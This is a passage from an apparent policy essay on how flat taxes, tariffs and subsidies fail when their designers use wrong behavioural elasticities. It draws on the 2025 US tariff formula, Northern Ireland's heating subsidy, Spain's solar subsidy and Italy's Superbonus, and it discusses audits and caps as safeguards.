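In 2018, Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht trained linear controllers, which set the force on each joint to a weighted sum of the sensor readings, to move simulated robots. The controllers matched much more complex neural networks on standard tests. Some of them made a simulated humanoid travel sideways or backwards, in gaits that few engineers would try on a real machine. Even linear controllers could therefore find odd solutions that suited the simulator. But nobody ran these controllers on physical robots, so the experiment doesn't measure how much worse they would have performed there.

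### An AI-designed pandemic policy under changed assumptions

Trott and colleagues directly tested how errors in a simulator affected an interpretable policy. Their simulation covered the 50 US states and Washington, DC, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each state chose one of ten levels of restrictions and could change it at most once every 28 days. The federal government chose one of 20 levels of daily payments, from nothing to about $55 per person, and could change it every 90 days.

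The log-linear rules in this simulation are easy to read, but they have many parameters. For each level of restrictions, a state's rule adds up weighted inputs, such as the numbers of infected and vaccinated people, and the level with the highest total is the most likely choice. The states share these weights, but each state also has its own baseline preference for each of the ten levels, which adds 510 parameters. The weights helped Trott and colleagues see, for example, that the rules relaxed restrictions over time regardless of how the pandemic was going, a tendency they suggest an official might want to correct.

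Trott and colleagues fitted the simulation to data from 2020 and trained the rules on it. In the simulation, the rules achieved 4.7 percent more national welfare, a measure combining deaths and economic output, than the policies governments had used. The researchers then changed the simulation without retraining the rules. They varied how strongly the spread of the virus responded to restrictions by up to 15 percent in either direction, and how strongly unemployment responded by up to 50 percent. The rules still did better than the real policies in most combinations, but not when both responses changed strongly.

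This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that simplicity made the log-linear rules robust, because Trott and colleagues didn't run the same test on a neural network or a one-parameter rule. Part of the robustness probably comes from feedback. If the virus spread faster than the simulation had predicted, the rules tightened restrictions in response to the higher infection numbers, while the historical policies stayed as they were. A flat tax has no such correction unless the government revises the rate.

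The test also left out the response that matters most for the subsidies. In the simulation, federal payments make unemployment less painful for a state, which then accepts stricter rules. The strength of this response depends on the curvature of a formula for the value of economic output. Trott and colleagues chose this curvature instead of estimating it, and they didn't vary it in the test.

With the federal government's original goal, the AI-designed policy paid out $35 billion on average, compared with $630 billion in reality. When Trott and colleagues quadrupled the weight the federal government put on health relative to the economy, the payments rose to $4.4 trillion, about 125 times the original $35 billion. If states responded less to money than the formula assumes, much of that spending would not improve health.

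### One tax rate for several models

The method that worked best for interest rates can also be used to set a flat tax. Suppose a designer who wants to raise revenue has two models, one with an elasticity of 0.1 and the other with 0.9, and can't tell which is right. The rate that maximizes average revenue across the two models is about 74 percent, for the same reason that this was the best single rate for two groups with those elasticities.

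| Rate chosen for | Rate | Revenue lost if the elasticity is 0.1 | Revenue lost if it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 0.1 | 91% | 0% | 61% |
| Elasticity of 0.9 | 53% | 32% | 0% |
| Both | 74% | 10% | 18% |

Every row uses the same form of tax, but the largest possible loss falls from 61 percent to 18 percent when the designer uses both models to choose the rate. This improvement depends on the real elasticity lying between the two models' values. If it were 2.36, the highest of the economists' values given earlier, the compromise rate of 74 percent would lose about three quarters of the attainable revenue.

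## What happened when governments set simple rates on wrong estimates of response?

Four policies show what can happen when a government sets a simple rate and people respond very differently from what officials assumed: the American "reciprocal" tariffs of 2025, a heating subsidy in Northern Ireland, a solar subsidy in Spain and a renovation subsidy in Italy. People made all of these decisions, and most of what went wrong was a mistake. The cases therefore show how a wrong estimate affects a simple rule, but they aren't evidence that anyone deliberately exploited a model. They are also well-known failures, so they can't show how often simple rules go wrong.

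### One tariff rate per country

On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced tariffs of 10 to 50 percent, with one rate for each country. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) published the formula behind them:

tariff = (m − x) / (ε × φ × m).

Here m is the value of American imports from a country and x is the value of American exports to it, so m − x is the trade deficit. The elasticity ε is the percentage fall in imports when import prices rise by 1 percent. The pass-through φ is the percentage rise in import prices when the tariff rises by one percentage point. The formula gives the tariff that would supposedly eliminate the deficit. The administration then halved the result and applied a minimum of 10 percent.

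USTR set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25, so each point of tariff would raise import prices by 0.25 percent and cut imports by 1 percent. Suppose the United States imports $100 million from a country and exports $50 million to it. Each point of tariff would cut imports by $1 million, so closing the gap would take 50 points. The country would face half that, a tariff of 25 percent. Since 4 × 0.25 = 1, the elasticities have no effect on the result, and *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (Axios, 2025) told readers they could ignore them.

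Within two days, Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, had found an error, which they explained in *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025). USTR had used a figure for retail prices where the formula called for import prices. In the study USTR cited, the prices importers paid rose by 0.945 percent for each point of tariff, while the evidence for retail prices was more mixed. With φ at 0.945, each point of tariff would cut imports by 3.78 percent. The highest rate, for Lesotho, would fall from 50 to 13.2 percent, and all but 12 countries and territories would face the 10 percent minimum.

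An unnamed White House official replied that the retail figure was the right one because people compare retail prices when they choose between a BMW and a Chevy. The official added that an elasticity of 2 might be more reasonable than 4, and that using it would have doubled the tariffs. In AEI's *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025), Corinth and Veuger answered that USTR itself had defined φ as the response of import prices. Brent Neiman, one of the economists behind the cited study, agreed that USTR should have used a value close to 0.95.

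The retail argument could work, but only with a different ε. The product of ε and φ is how far imports fall for each point of tariff. If retail prices rise only a quarter as much as import prices, ε must be four times as large when measured against retail prices to give the same fall in imports. Combining a retail φ with an ε for import prices makes the response look about a quarter of its real size.

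### What the tariffs did to prices and imports

Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026), in *Tariffs in 2025*, measured the response using import records up to late 2025. They estimated that importers paid about 90 percent of the tariffs through higher prices, with a range of 80 to 100 percent depending on the method. Corinth and Veuger were therefore right about φ. In a separate study of five retailers, retail prices rose by only about 20 percent of the tariff increase. Both results can be true because the cost of the imported product may be only a fifth of what a shopper pays.

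But USTR's ε also seems to have been wrong. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal found that the value of imports fell by about 1.8 percent for each 1 percent that a tariff added to the price, which implies an ε of about 2. USTR's φ was too low and its ε too high, so the errors partly offset each other. Correcting only φ gives a response about twice as large as the measured one.

The table shows how the rates would change with different estimates. It uses the administration's halving and its 10 percent minimum.

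| Estimate | Fall in imports per point of tariff | Lesotho | Vietnam | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House official's alternative (ε = 2, φ = 0.25) | 0.5% | 100% | 92% | 40% |
| USTR's formula (ε = 4, φ = 0.25) | 1% | 50% | 46% | 20% |
| Measured in 2025 | 1.8% | 28% | 25% | 11% |
| AEI's correction (ε = 4, φ = 0.945) | 3.8% | 13% | 12% | 10% |

Given its standard error, the measured response could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.8 percent, a range that includes USTR's assumption but not AEI's correction. The estimate covers only the first few months, and trade often takes years to adjust fully. It also includes buyers who switched from one foreign supplier to another, which reduces the deficit with one country but increases it with another.

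As with a subsidy set to reach a target, halving the assumed response doubles the rate. USTR also used the same elasticities for all countries, so the errors couldn't cancel out. LAist, a public radio news site, pointed out that the formula treats bananas, oil and computers alike.

### Was the elasticity the main problem?

Many critics thought the formula had no sound basis. Corinth and Veuger, who corrected φ only for the sake of argument, noted that trade deficits also depend on international investment, supply chains and geography. The White House presented the results as a measure of foreign tariffs and trade barriers, but Cole objected in *Trump's Reciprocal Tariff Calculations Are Nonsense, Will Punish Mutually Beneficial Trade* that it hadn't measured any of those barriers. National Taxpayers Union's *How to Recalculate the Reciprocal Tariffs* lists further problems. For example, Iraq's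 rate was high because the United States buys its oil, even though oil was exempt from the tariff.

The elasticities may not have determined the rates. Because they cancel exactly, officials could have started with the ratio of the deficit to imports and added the elasticities afterwards. If so, they chose the model because it was convenient and were not misled by it. The available accounts don't settle whether this happened. The White House first credited the Council of Economic Advisers, but its chairman said someone else in the administration had suggested the formula. The director of the National Economic Council pointed to USTR, and the Treasury secretary denied involvement.

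Nobody seems to have isolated the cost of the wrong elasticity. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal estimate that all the tariff increases of 2025 together had an effect on American welfare between a loss of 0.13 percent of GDP and a gain of 0.10 percent. Their model leaves out investment and the effects of uncertainty, and including them could make the losses larger. The formula was supposed to close trade deficits, but the overall goods deficit grew by 2.2 percent in 2025. That isn't a clean test of the formula, because many other things affect the deficit and the administration soon changed the rates.

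On April 9, a week after the announcement and after a sharp fall in financial markets, Trump suspended most of the country-specific rates and left the 10 percent minimum in place. USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations* lists the orders that followed, including one on July 7 that extended the pause and one on July 31 that set new rates. It also lists deals with the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and many others.

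These changes didn't remove the formula's influence. The tariffs that countries actually faced in December 2025 still had a correlation of 0.49 with the rates announced in April. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal found that countries faced higher tariffs where the US trade deficit with them was larger relative to US imports, after accounting for income, distance and other characteristics. Lesotho's average rate was 36.3 percent, among the highest in the world.

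The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs on February 20, 2026, by six votes to three. It held that the emergency law Trump had used doesn't authorize tariffs, so the elasticities played no part in the decision (Ropes & Gray, *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs*, 2026). The Court left refunds to lower courts, according to the accounting firm EY (2026).

Trump replaced the tariffs with a temporary surcharge under a different law, which limits such measures to 150 days unless Congress extends them. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) gives the initial rate as 10 percent for all countries, while Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, writing a month later, give 15 percent for most of them. The new rule was simpler because officials didn't need each country's elasticity or bilateral deficit to calculate it.

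### A heating subsidy above the price of fuel

Northern Ireland's Renewable Heat Incentive (RHI) was close to a pure linear subsidy. From November 2012, the government paid businesses a fixed amount for each kilowatt-hour of heat from renewable sources, including 5.9 pence for heat from medium-sized wood-pellet boilers. It promised to pay for 20 years, with no limit on a boiler's hours or on the scheme's total cost.

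Cambridge Economic Policy Associates (CEPA), the consultants who designed the payments, assumed that a typical boiler would run 17 percent of the time. They intended the payment to give the boiler's owner a return of about 12 percent a year on the investment. They treated running time as fixed, much as the simplest tax simulations treat working hours.

But the pellets cost only 4.39 pence per kilowatt-hour. Officials calculated that energy lost in the boiler raised the cost to 5.2 pence per kilowatt-hour of heat, which still left a business with a profit of 0.7 pence. At these prices, running a 99-kilowatt boiler all year instead of 17 percent of the time would have earned a business about £5,000 more, even if it was heating an empty building.

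Many businesses could earn high returns without wasting heat. Poultry farms, for example, needed far more heat than CEPA had assumed. Coghlin, O'Brien and MacLean (2020), in *The Report of the Independent Public Inquiry*, cite a government calculation that a boiler running half the time would earn a return of 73 percent instead of 12. Officials made that calculation in 2016, more than three years after the launch.

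A wrong cost comparison was partly responsible. In June 2011, CEPA proposed payments that it correctly concluded didn't exceed the cost of fuel, so it saw no need for a second, lower rate for boilers that ran for many hours. In February 2012, after a public consultation in which businesses asked for more money, CEPA raised the payment to 5.9 pence. Its spreadsheet automatically flagged that this was more than the cost of fuel and calculated a possible second rate, but CEPA didn't act on the warning or give the spreadsheet to the department. Officials then told the minister that the payment was still below the cost of fuel, although their documents contained both prices.

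The scheme in Great Britain made a similar assumption, that boilers would run 15 percent of the time, but it had two rates. After the first 1,314 hours in a year, the payment fell to 1.9 pence, which was too low to make wasting heat profitable. British officials had explained in March 2011 that the second rate would prevent waste and avoid overpaying businesses that needed a lot of heat. Extra hours cost the British government much less per unit than they did Northern Ireland. In this case, a rule with two rates was safer than a rule with one, because the lower rate limited the damage when the assumption about running time was wrong.

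The RHI Inquiry's report (2020) found that people in the heating market spotted the flaw within a few weeks. Before the launch, an official at Ofgem, the energy regulator that administered the scheme, had warned colleagues that a single rate would make abuse and wasted heat more likely, but nobody passed the warning on to the department. Janette O'Hagan, a member of the public, contacted the department repeatedly between 2013 and 2015. The department had also promised to start reviewing the scheme in January 2014, but never carried out the review.

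In November 2015, the government introduced a second, lower rate and an annual limit of 400,000 kilowatt-hours per boiler for new applicants. According to Coghlin (2020), in *Chairman's statement at the RHI Inquiry Report launch, Friday 13th March 2020*, the market adapted so quickly that the subsidy per unit of heat hardly changed. For instance, a business that installs several boilers can claim the higher rate on the first hours of each. The government closed the scheme to new applicants in February 2016. Officials did not fully understand that the payment exceeded the cost of fuel until July of that year, when the Northern Ireland Audit Office published its findings.

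The auditor estimated that the scheme would create a shortfall of about £140 million in Northern Ireland's budget over five years. *Cash-for-ash report paints devastating picture of NICS failings* (Dunton, 2020) puts the total subsidy bill at £490 million. Some of that money paid for useful heat from renewable fuel, so it wasn't all wasted. The scandal contributed to the collapse of Northern Ireland's government in January 2017. Coghlin concluded that errors and inattention, not corruption, had caused most of the problems.

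The government may then have overcorrected. Irish Farmers Journal's *Huge difference in renewable heat tariffs* reports that in 2020–21 a typical boiler earned 1.8 pence per kilowatt-hour for the first 1,314 hours and nothing after that, so it could earn at most £2,340 a year. An association of boiler owners calculated that a business with the same boiler in Great Britain could still be receiving £18,236 if it had joined before July 2014. In April 2020, after consultants had reviewed the costs again, the Department for the Economy proposed raising the payments in *Northern Ireland Renewable Heat Incentive Scheme* (2020).

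### Spain's solar target

In May 2007, Spain's Royal Decree 661/2007 offered solar power producers a fixed price for each kilowatt-hour they sold to the grid. Most plants received 42 to 44 euro cents, several times the market price of electricity, for 25 years. The decree set a target of 371 megawatts of solar capacity. Once capacity reached 85 percent of that target, the government would announce a deadline for joining at the same price, but it had to give developers at least 12 months to finish their plants.

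The government expected the price to attract enough plants to meet the target over several years, but capacity passed the 85 percent mark within about four months. In September 2007, the government set the deadline for September 2008, and developers rushed to finish before it. Spain had roughly 150 megawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2006 and about 3,400 at the end of 2008, around nine times the target. Support for solar power cost about €2.6 billion in 2009, although solar plants produced only a small part of the country's electricity.

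Officials underestimated how many plants the price would attract, and they also misjudged costs. The decree almost doubled the price for plants larger than 100 kilowatts, which are cheaper to build per unit of capacity than small rooftop systems. A better estimate of how investors respond to profit would have helped only if officials had also known how profitable those plants would be. The notice period made the result worse by giving investors a year to build at a price the government already knew was too high.

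In September 2008, a new decree cut the price by roughly a quarter and capped the capacity that could join each year. Construction almost stopped in 2009. Later governments also reduced payments to existing plants, and investors responded by filing many international arbitration claims.

### Italy's 110 percent credit

In May 2020, Italy introduced a tax credit called the Superbonus to revive the economy during the pandemic. A homeowner who spent €50,000 on insulation, a new heating system or protection against earthquakes could claim €55,000. Owners who didn't owe enough tax could sell the credit to a bank or transfer it to the builder. The program had spending limits for each home but no limit on its total cost.

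The official forecast was about €35 billion. By 2024, credits for energy improvements alone had exceeded €120 billion. They paid for work on about half a million buildings, a small share of the country's homes.

Earlier Italian credits had usually covered 50 to 65 percent of the cost. Homeowners had still paid a third to a half of the bill, so their response to those credits was a poor guide to what they would do at 110 percent. A constant elasticity can't describe the change, because it implies that demand grows without limit as the owner's share approaches zero. The number of homes and builders limited demand, but a forecaster couldn't have calculated those limits from the response to the earlier credits.

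Because the state paid the whole bill, homeowners also had little reason to bargain or look for a cheaper builder, so the cost of each renovation could rise along with the number of renovations. The credit had no overall limit, so nothing capped the spending that resulted from both errors. Some of the money went to fraud, which an elasticity of renovation would not normally include.

Italy's energy agency published regular figures on the program, and the cost passed the original forecast around the middle of 2022. The government's accounts reflected this more slowly because they spread the cost over the years in which people would use the credits. In March 2023, the national statistics office switched to counting the credits when owners earned them, which raised the recorded deficit for 2021 from 7.2 to 9.0 percent of GDP.

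In November 2022, the government cut the credit to 90 percent for most new projects in 2023, and in February 2023 it banned most new transfers of credits. It later reduced the rate to 70 and then 65 percent.

### How long the errors lasted

The table counts from the announcement of the American tariffs, the launch of the Northern Irish scheme, the start of the Spanish decree in June 2007, and July 2020, when Italian homeowners could first claim the credit.

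| Policy | First clear sign of the error | Time to that sign | Time until the government first changed the rate or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| American tariffs | Economists published a correction | 2 days | 1 week, for other reasons |
| Northern Irish heating subsidy | Businesses spotted the profit | A few weeks | 3 years |
| Spanish solar subsidy | Capacity reached 85 percent of the target | About 4 months | 16 months |
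| Italian renovation credit | Cost passed the forecast | About 2 years | 2 years and 4 months |

The dates aren't fully comparable, because a published correction is much clearer evidence of a wrong estimate than a rising cost is. Several people had also criticized the Italian credit before its cost passed the forecast.

Spain delayed changing its rule after noticing the error because it had promised developers a year's notice. In Northern Ireland, the businesses that first noticed the error had little reason to complain, and officials needed new legislation to change or close the scheme. Changing the rule for newcomers also left most earlier commitments in place, since Northern Ireland had promised payments for 20 years and Spain for 25.

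## Does a single visible rate make the exploitation easier to spot?

Economists found the error in the American tariff formula within two days, partly because the US Trade Representative had published its elasticities. A government that announces only a flat tax rate gives critics less information, but if they know its aims, they can work out the elasticity behind the rate.

### Running the formula backwards

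Rearranging the formula for the best flat tax, τ = (1 − ḡ) / (1 − ḡ + e), gives the elasticity that a rate implies:

e = (1 − ḡ) × (1 − τ) / τ.

In the earlier example, a designer who wanted only revenue relied on a simulated elasticity of 0.1 and set a rate of 91 percent. An outsider who knows the rate and the aim can calculate the elasticity as 0.09 / 0.91 = 0.10, without access to the simulation, and compare it with research on real taxpayers. A 2012 review by Saez, Slemrod and Giertz, quoted in Lockwood and Weinzierl's *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy* (2016), puts the best available estimates between 0.12 and 0.40. The designer would have to explain why the simulated elasticity is below that range.

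This check is most precise at high rates, where errors in the elasticity can cause the most harm. Moving from a rate of 90 to 91 percent changes the implied elasticity by only about 0.01, compared with 0.11 when moving from 30 to 31 percent. So if a politician rounds a high rate to a convenient number, the implied elasticity barely changes.

Subsidies that aim at an announced target are even easier to check, because their formula contains no welfare weight. If a government says that $139 per solar panel will double uptake, it must believe that each extra dollar raises uptake by about 0.5 percent.

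A schedule with many rates is much harder to check than a single rate. Saez's formula for separate brackets requires the number of people at each income, which is available from tax statistics. It also requires how strongly the people in each bracket respond (the elasticity) and how much the government values a dollar left with those above it (the welfare weight). For a schedule with seven rates, an outsider would have to find up to seven elasticities and seven welfare weights.

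*Revealed preferences for redistribution and government's elasticity expectations* (Kärkkäinen, 2013) tries to infer the elasticities implied by Finland's 1995 tax and benefit rules. The elasticity here is the percentage by which an income group grows when the gain from moving up into it rises by 1 percent. The paper divides a sample of childless adults into people with little or no pay and five equal-sized groups of workers. For the best-paid group, the same rules implied an elasticity of 0.10, 0.36 or 0.76, depending on how strongly the government was assumed to favor redistribution. For the middle group of workers, the elasticity ranged from 0.25 to 2.79.

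A schedule gives an auditor one kind of evidence that a flat tax can't, because its rates have to be consistent with one another. When Kärkkäinen put ordinary elasticities into the formula for 1995, the welfare weight of the lowest-paid workers came out negative, as if the government wanted them to be poorer. That is implausible, so Kärkkäinen suggested that the government might have expected different elasticities. If a simulation is wrong about one bracket, a similar anomaly could appear in an otherwise sensible schedule.

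### When a wrong elasticity looks like a taste for redistribution

An outsider who doesn't know the government's aims has one equation with two unknowns, the elasticity and the welfare weight. The table shows the elasticity that each flat rate implies under two welfare weights.

| Announced rate | Implied elasticity if only revenue counts (ḡ = 0) | Implied elasticity if ḡ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
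| 80% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 67% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 33% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose a designer values a dollar left with taxpayers at half a dollar of public money. The real elasticity is 0.25, so the best rate is 67 percent, but the simulated elasticity is only 0.125, so the designer chooses 80 percent. A critic who assumes that the government wants only revenue calculates from the 80 percent rate an elasticity of 0.25, which matches the evidence. The critic concludes that the government strongly favors redistribution and misses the simulation error that raised the rate.

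Preferences can justify a tax rate only up to a point. As long as the welfare weight isn't negative, a rate of 80 percent implies an elasticity of at most 0.25. If good evidence shows that people respond more strongly than that, the rate is above the revenue peak, and lowering it would raise more money and leave taxpayers better off. A single rate therefore exposes errors that push it past the peak, but if the rate is below the peak, some welfare weight will always justify it.

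Subsidies that pay for a known benefit have the same problem, but with the size of the benefit instead of the welfare weight. In the solar example, where each panel was worth $100 to other people, a subsidy of $65 implied that an extra dollar raises uptake by about 2 percent. If officials instead say a panel is worth $115 to others, the same subsidy implies about 1 percent.

Economists who study real tax systems have run into this difficulty. They usually assume an elasticity and solve for the welfare weights, which is called the inverse-optimum approach. Lockwood and Weinzierl applied it to American federal income tax rates from 1979 to 2010. With an elasticity of 0.3, the rates in 1990, 2000 and 2010 were optimal only if a dollar for the top 1 percent of earners was worth more than 60 cents spread evenly over the population. Economists usually assume it is worth close to nothing. To get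 a weight near zero, Lockwood and Weinzierl had to raise the elasticity to between about 1.0 and 1.4.

Lockwood and Weinzierl then looked for evidence of what people had believed. Official estimates of the elasticity had stayed low, which counts against the second explanation, but they found no survey that measured the public's own estimate. Most Americans said they wanted high earners to pay more, which suggests a third possibility, that the tax system didn't reflect the public's preferences at all. They concluded that the existing data couldn't show which explanation was right.

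The American corporate tax is a closer match for the flat tax because it has a single federal rate. Swonder and Vergara (2025), in *A Sufficient Statistics Approach to Optimal Corporate Taxes*, asked what would justify the rate of 21 percent that followed the 2017 tax cut. They used an elasticity of taxable profits of 0.46, which other researchers had estimated from the same cut. The rate is then optimal if

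g(owners) = 0.72 − 0.14 × g(top workers),

where each g is the value of a dollar for that group relative to a dollar for the average worker. Top workers are the best-paid 5 percent within each firm, and they matter because their wages rise when the tax falls. If they count as much as the average worker, the weight on firm owners has to be 0.58. If they count half as much, it has to be 0.65.

Those pairs all assume the same elasticity. Under the same formula, with top workers given full weight, a government that placed no value on the owners' income could also choose 21 percent if it believed the elasticity was about 1.3. Swonder and Vergara found published estimates both above and below that value, so an outsider can't tell from the rate whether the government cares about shareholders or expects profits to shrink.

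A rate may also reflect past rates rather than taste or elasticity. All the major Dutch parties submit detailed tax plans to an official economic bureau before each national election, according to Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen. Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017) calculated the welfare weights behind these plans in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* and found that every party's weights were close to those of the existing tax system. If parties mostly start from the current rates and adjust them a little, an outsider may infer an elasticity that nobody ever believed.

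### Errors that lead to ordinary rates

If the real elasticity is 2 and the simulated one is 1, a designer who wants to maximize revenue sets a rate of 50 percent when 33 percent would be best. That ordinary-looking rate raises about 16 percent less revenue than the best one would. The loss was only 12 percent in the earlier example, where the real elasticity was 0.5 and the rate was a much more alarming 83 percent.

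If the tax starts at 30 percent with an average income of $50,000, the designer expects revenue to rise from $15,000 to $17,900 per person, but it falls to $12,800.

Running the formula backwards, from the rate to the elasticity, would make matters worse here. A rate of 50 percent implies an elasticity of 1, well above the range of 0.12 to 0.40 in the 2012 review. A critic would accuse the designer of exaggerating how much people respond and might call for a higher rate, when the best rate is lower. This exact case is unlikely, since an elasticity of 2 is near the top of what economists have proposed. But the check fails in the same way whenever the simulation and the published research are wrong in the same direction. Language models may be prone to sharing the research's errors, since they are trained partly on economists' writing.

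### Unusual rates that are right

If the real elasticity is between 0.12 and 0.40, a designer who wants only revenue should set a flat tax between 71 and 89 percent. Anyone who treats rates above 70 percent as a sign of a broken model would therefore reject the correct rate.

A careful designer's rate can look suspicious too. The compromise rate of 74 percent for two models with elasticities of 0.1 and 0.9 implies an elasticity of 0.35, which neither model contains. Lockwood and colleagues found that allowing for uncertainty about the elasticity raised top income tax rates by 5 to 7 percentage points above those for the best single estimate. If the same adjustment applied to a flat tax, a designer whose best estimate is 0.4 would raise the rate from 71 percent to about 77 percent. An outsider would calculate an elasticity of 0.30 from that rate and might conclude that the designer had underestimated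 people's response.

### Do people catch the mistakes of a model they can see?

Even when the arithmetic would reveal an error, someone has to notice that something needs checking. Experiments on other kinds of prediction suggest that showing people how a model works doesn't reliably help them notice.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions. Some participants also saw how the model worked, for example that it added $350,000 for each bathroom. In most of the experiments, the model used two features for some people and eight for others.

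The model didn't account for the balance between bathrooms and bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see how the model worked stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't. The same thing happened with 750 new participants after the researchers divided the prices by ten to bring them nearer to the national average. People who could see how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing its predictions, but this didn't help them correct its mistake.

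In the third experiment, 1,000 people gave their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, and seeing its workings made no difference to how well they corrected its errors. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested whether the extra numbers on the screen had distracted participants from the odd apartments. Half of them saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Without the message, people who saw the workings again did worse than people who didn't, but with it the two groups didn't differ significantly.

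When a simulated population that matches the economy at a tax rate of 30 percent is used to recommend a rate of 91 percent, the prediction is far from the cases the simulation fits well, much like the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment. The experiments suggest telling reviewers explicitly that the recommendation is an extrapolation, and asking them to estimate the elasticity before they see the proposed rate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend similar measures for decision aids in general, but only as ideas for further testing.

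The participants were members of the public, and trained economists might do better. The researchers used the visible coefficients to work out which apartments the model would get wrong. Seeing a model's coefficients can therefore help experts who are already looking for a fault, as the economists who corrected the tariff formula were.

A newer experiment also found that showing people how a model works had little effect. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals. Some saw charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day. Those who saw the charts were slightly more willing to use the model and made slightly smaller errors, but neither difference was reliable. The study tested whether people would rely on a generally good model, so it provides little evidence about whether they would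 catch a serious mistake.

People who review an AI system's answers often accept wrong ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants worked on 122 questions that an AI model was unsure about, and one group saw the model's two most likely answers. That group adopted the model's suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of each question, without seeing the model's answers, didn't show the same overreliance.

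How an AI system presents its help also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several versions of a fact-checking assistant. One version raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the assistant's overall judgment was right, and didn't reduce it when the judgment was wrong. Other versions helped when the assistant was right but made people less accurate when it was wrong.

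Missing information seems especially hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read explanations from an AI model that contained different kinds of error. When an explanation left something out, people missed the problem and still reported high trust in the model or strong agreement with it in 35 to 42 percent of cases, compared with 9 to 14 percent for contradictions and invented facts. Voters may likewise not notice the omission when a government publishes a tax rate without the elasticity it is based on.

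These experiments suggest that reviewers need more than a simple rule and a clear explanation of it, although none of them asked people to audit a tax or a subsidy.

### What to publish beside the rate

If a designer publishes the elasticity and the welfare weight along with the rate, outsiders don't have to infer two unknowns from one number. They can check whether the three numbers are consistent and argue about each one separately. For example, an economist can challenge the elasticity with evidence, and a voter can object to the welfare weight.

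The elasticity also needs a source. Kärkkäinen notes that Finnish officials had no elasticity to look up because their models held behavior fixed, but that the calculations would reveal one if the government switched to models in which people respond. With learning agents or language models, the designer has to measure the elasticity in the simulation, at both the current and proposed rates.

Finally, the designer should show how the best rate changes with the elasticity, so that readers can see how much the rate depends on a number economists dispute. Swonder and Vergara provide such a curve for the corporate tax. With no weight on owners and typical values for everything else, the best rate is 38.2 percent at an elasticity of 0.17, 28.3 percent at 0.58 and 18.6 percent at 1.4.

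For a flat tax of 80 percent that aims only at revenue, the disclosure could include the elasticity the designer used, 0.25, and the best rates for elasticities of 0.12 (89 percent) and 0.40 (71 percent). It should also include how much revenue would be lost if the designer's elasticity were wrong, because a wide range of best rates can make a choice look riskier than it is. The 80 percent rate would lose only about 3 percent of the attainable revenue if the elasticity were 0.12 or 0.40, but 36 percent if it were 1.

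*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) proposes broader rules for simulations that use language models. The official record would show who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios, who validated the results and what the model can't capture. Whoever commissioned the simulation wouldn't control its validation, and the people affected could formally contest the simulation. The paper also warns that once a simulation's output enters the policy record, later modelers may treat it as an established baseline. Modelers could then use an elasticity from one simulation as evidence for the next.

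### Choosing the model after the rate

A designer who already has a rate in mind can satisfy most of these requirements honestly. Swonder and Vergara collected 25 published estimates of how taxable profits respond to tax, which ranged from 0.08 to 4.79. Six of them, from 0.08 to 1.33, came from one South African study. In their calculations, using the highest estimate instead of the 25th percentile lowers the best corporate rate from 38.2 to 7.7 percent. A designer could therefore justify almost any rate in between by citing a published paper.

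For a flat tax, the designer can adjust the welfare weight too. With an elasticity of 0.12, the lowest value in the 2012 review, the designer can justify any rate from 0 to 89 percent by choosing a welfare weight between zero and one. Publishing the elasticity and the weight forces the designer to defend them in public, but it doesn't show whether the designer chose them to fit a rate already picked.

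Simulations make this kind of search easy. Suppose the real elasticity is 0.5, and that reasonable choices of language model, prompt and calibration data give simulated elasticities that are right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the designer tries 20 versions and keeps the one with the lowest elasticity, that elasticity will typically be about 0.13. A designer who wants to maximize revenue would then set a rate of 89 percent, which would raise about 23 percent less than the best rate.

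The designer could publish that version's elasticity, explain how the simulation produced it, state the welfare weight and draw the curve without making a false statement. An outsider who ran the formula backwards would get 0.13, which is just inside the published range. To discover the problem, the outsider would need the results of the other 19 versions, and the designer has a strong incentive to leave them out.

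## What does limit the damage, if simplicity alone does not?

A government can limit the damage from a wrong elasticity without finding the right one. It can rule out extreme rates, pick a rate that does tolerably well under several elasticities, change the rate in small steps, or adjust it according to what people do. It can also take the choice of elasticity away from the designer. Each remedy can make the policy worse if the model was right, and some do little against a designer who picks a model to justify a preferred rate.

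### Capping the rate

Suppose the legislature caps the flat tax at 50 percent. In the running example, the designer wants revenue and relies on a simulated elasticity of 0.1 when the real one is 0.5. Without the cap, the designer sets the tax at 91 percent and loses $6,600 per person compared with the best rate. The cap reduces that loss to $1,900, or about 4 percent of today's average income. But if the real elasticity is 0.1, as simulated, the cap costs $12,900 per person, or 26 percent of today's income.

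This cap raises revenue on average only if there is at least a 73 percent chance that the real elasticity is 0.5 rather than 0.1. For a looser cap of 80 percent, that chance need only be 26 percent, because the cap still prevents most of the damage and costs only $1,800 if the simulation is right. Neither cap helps when simulated people respond more strongly than real people do, since the designer's rate is then too low.

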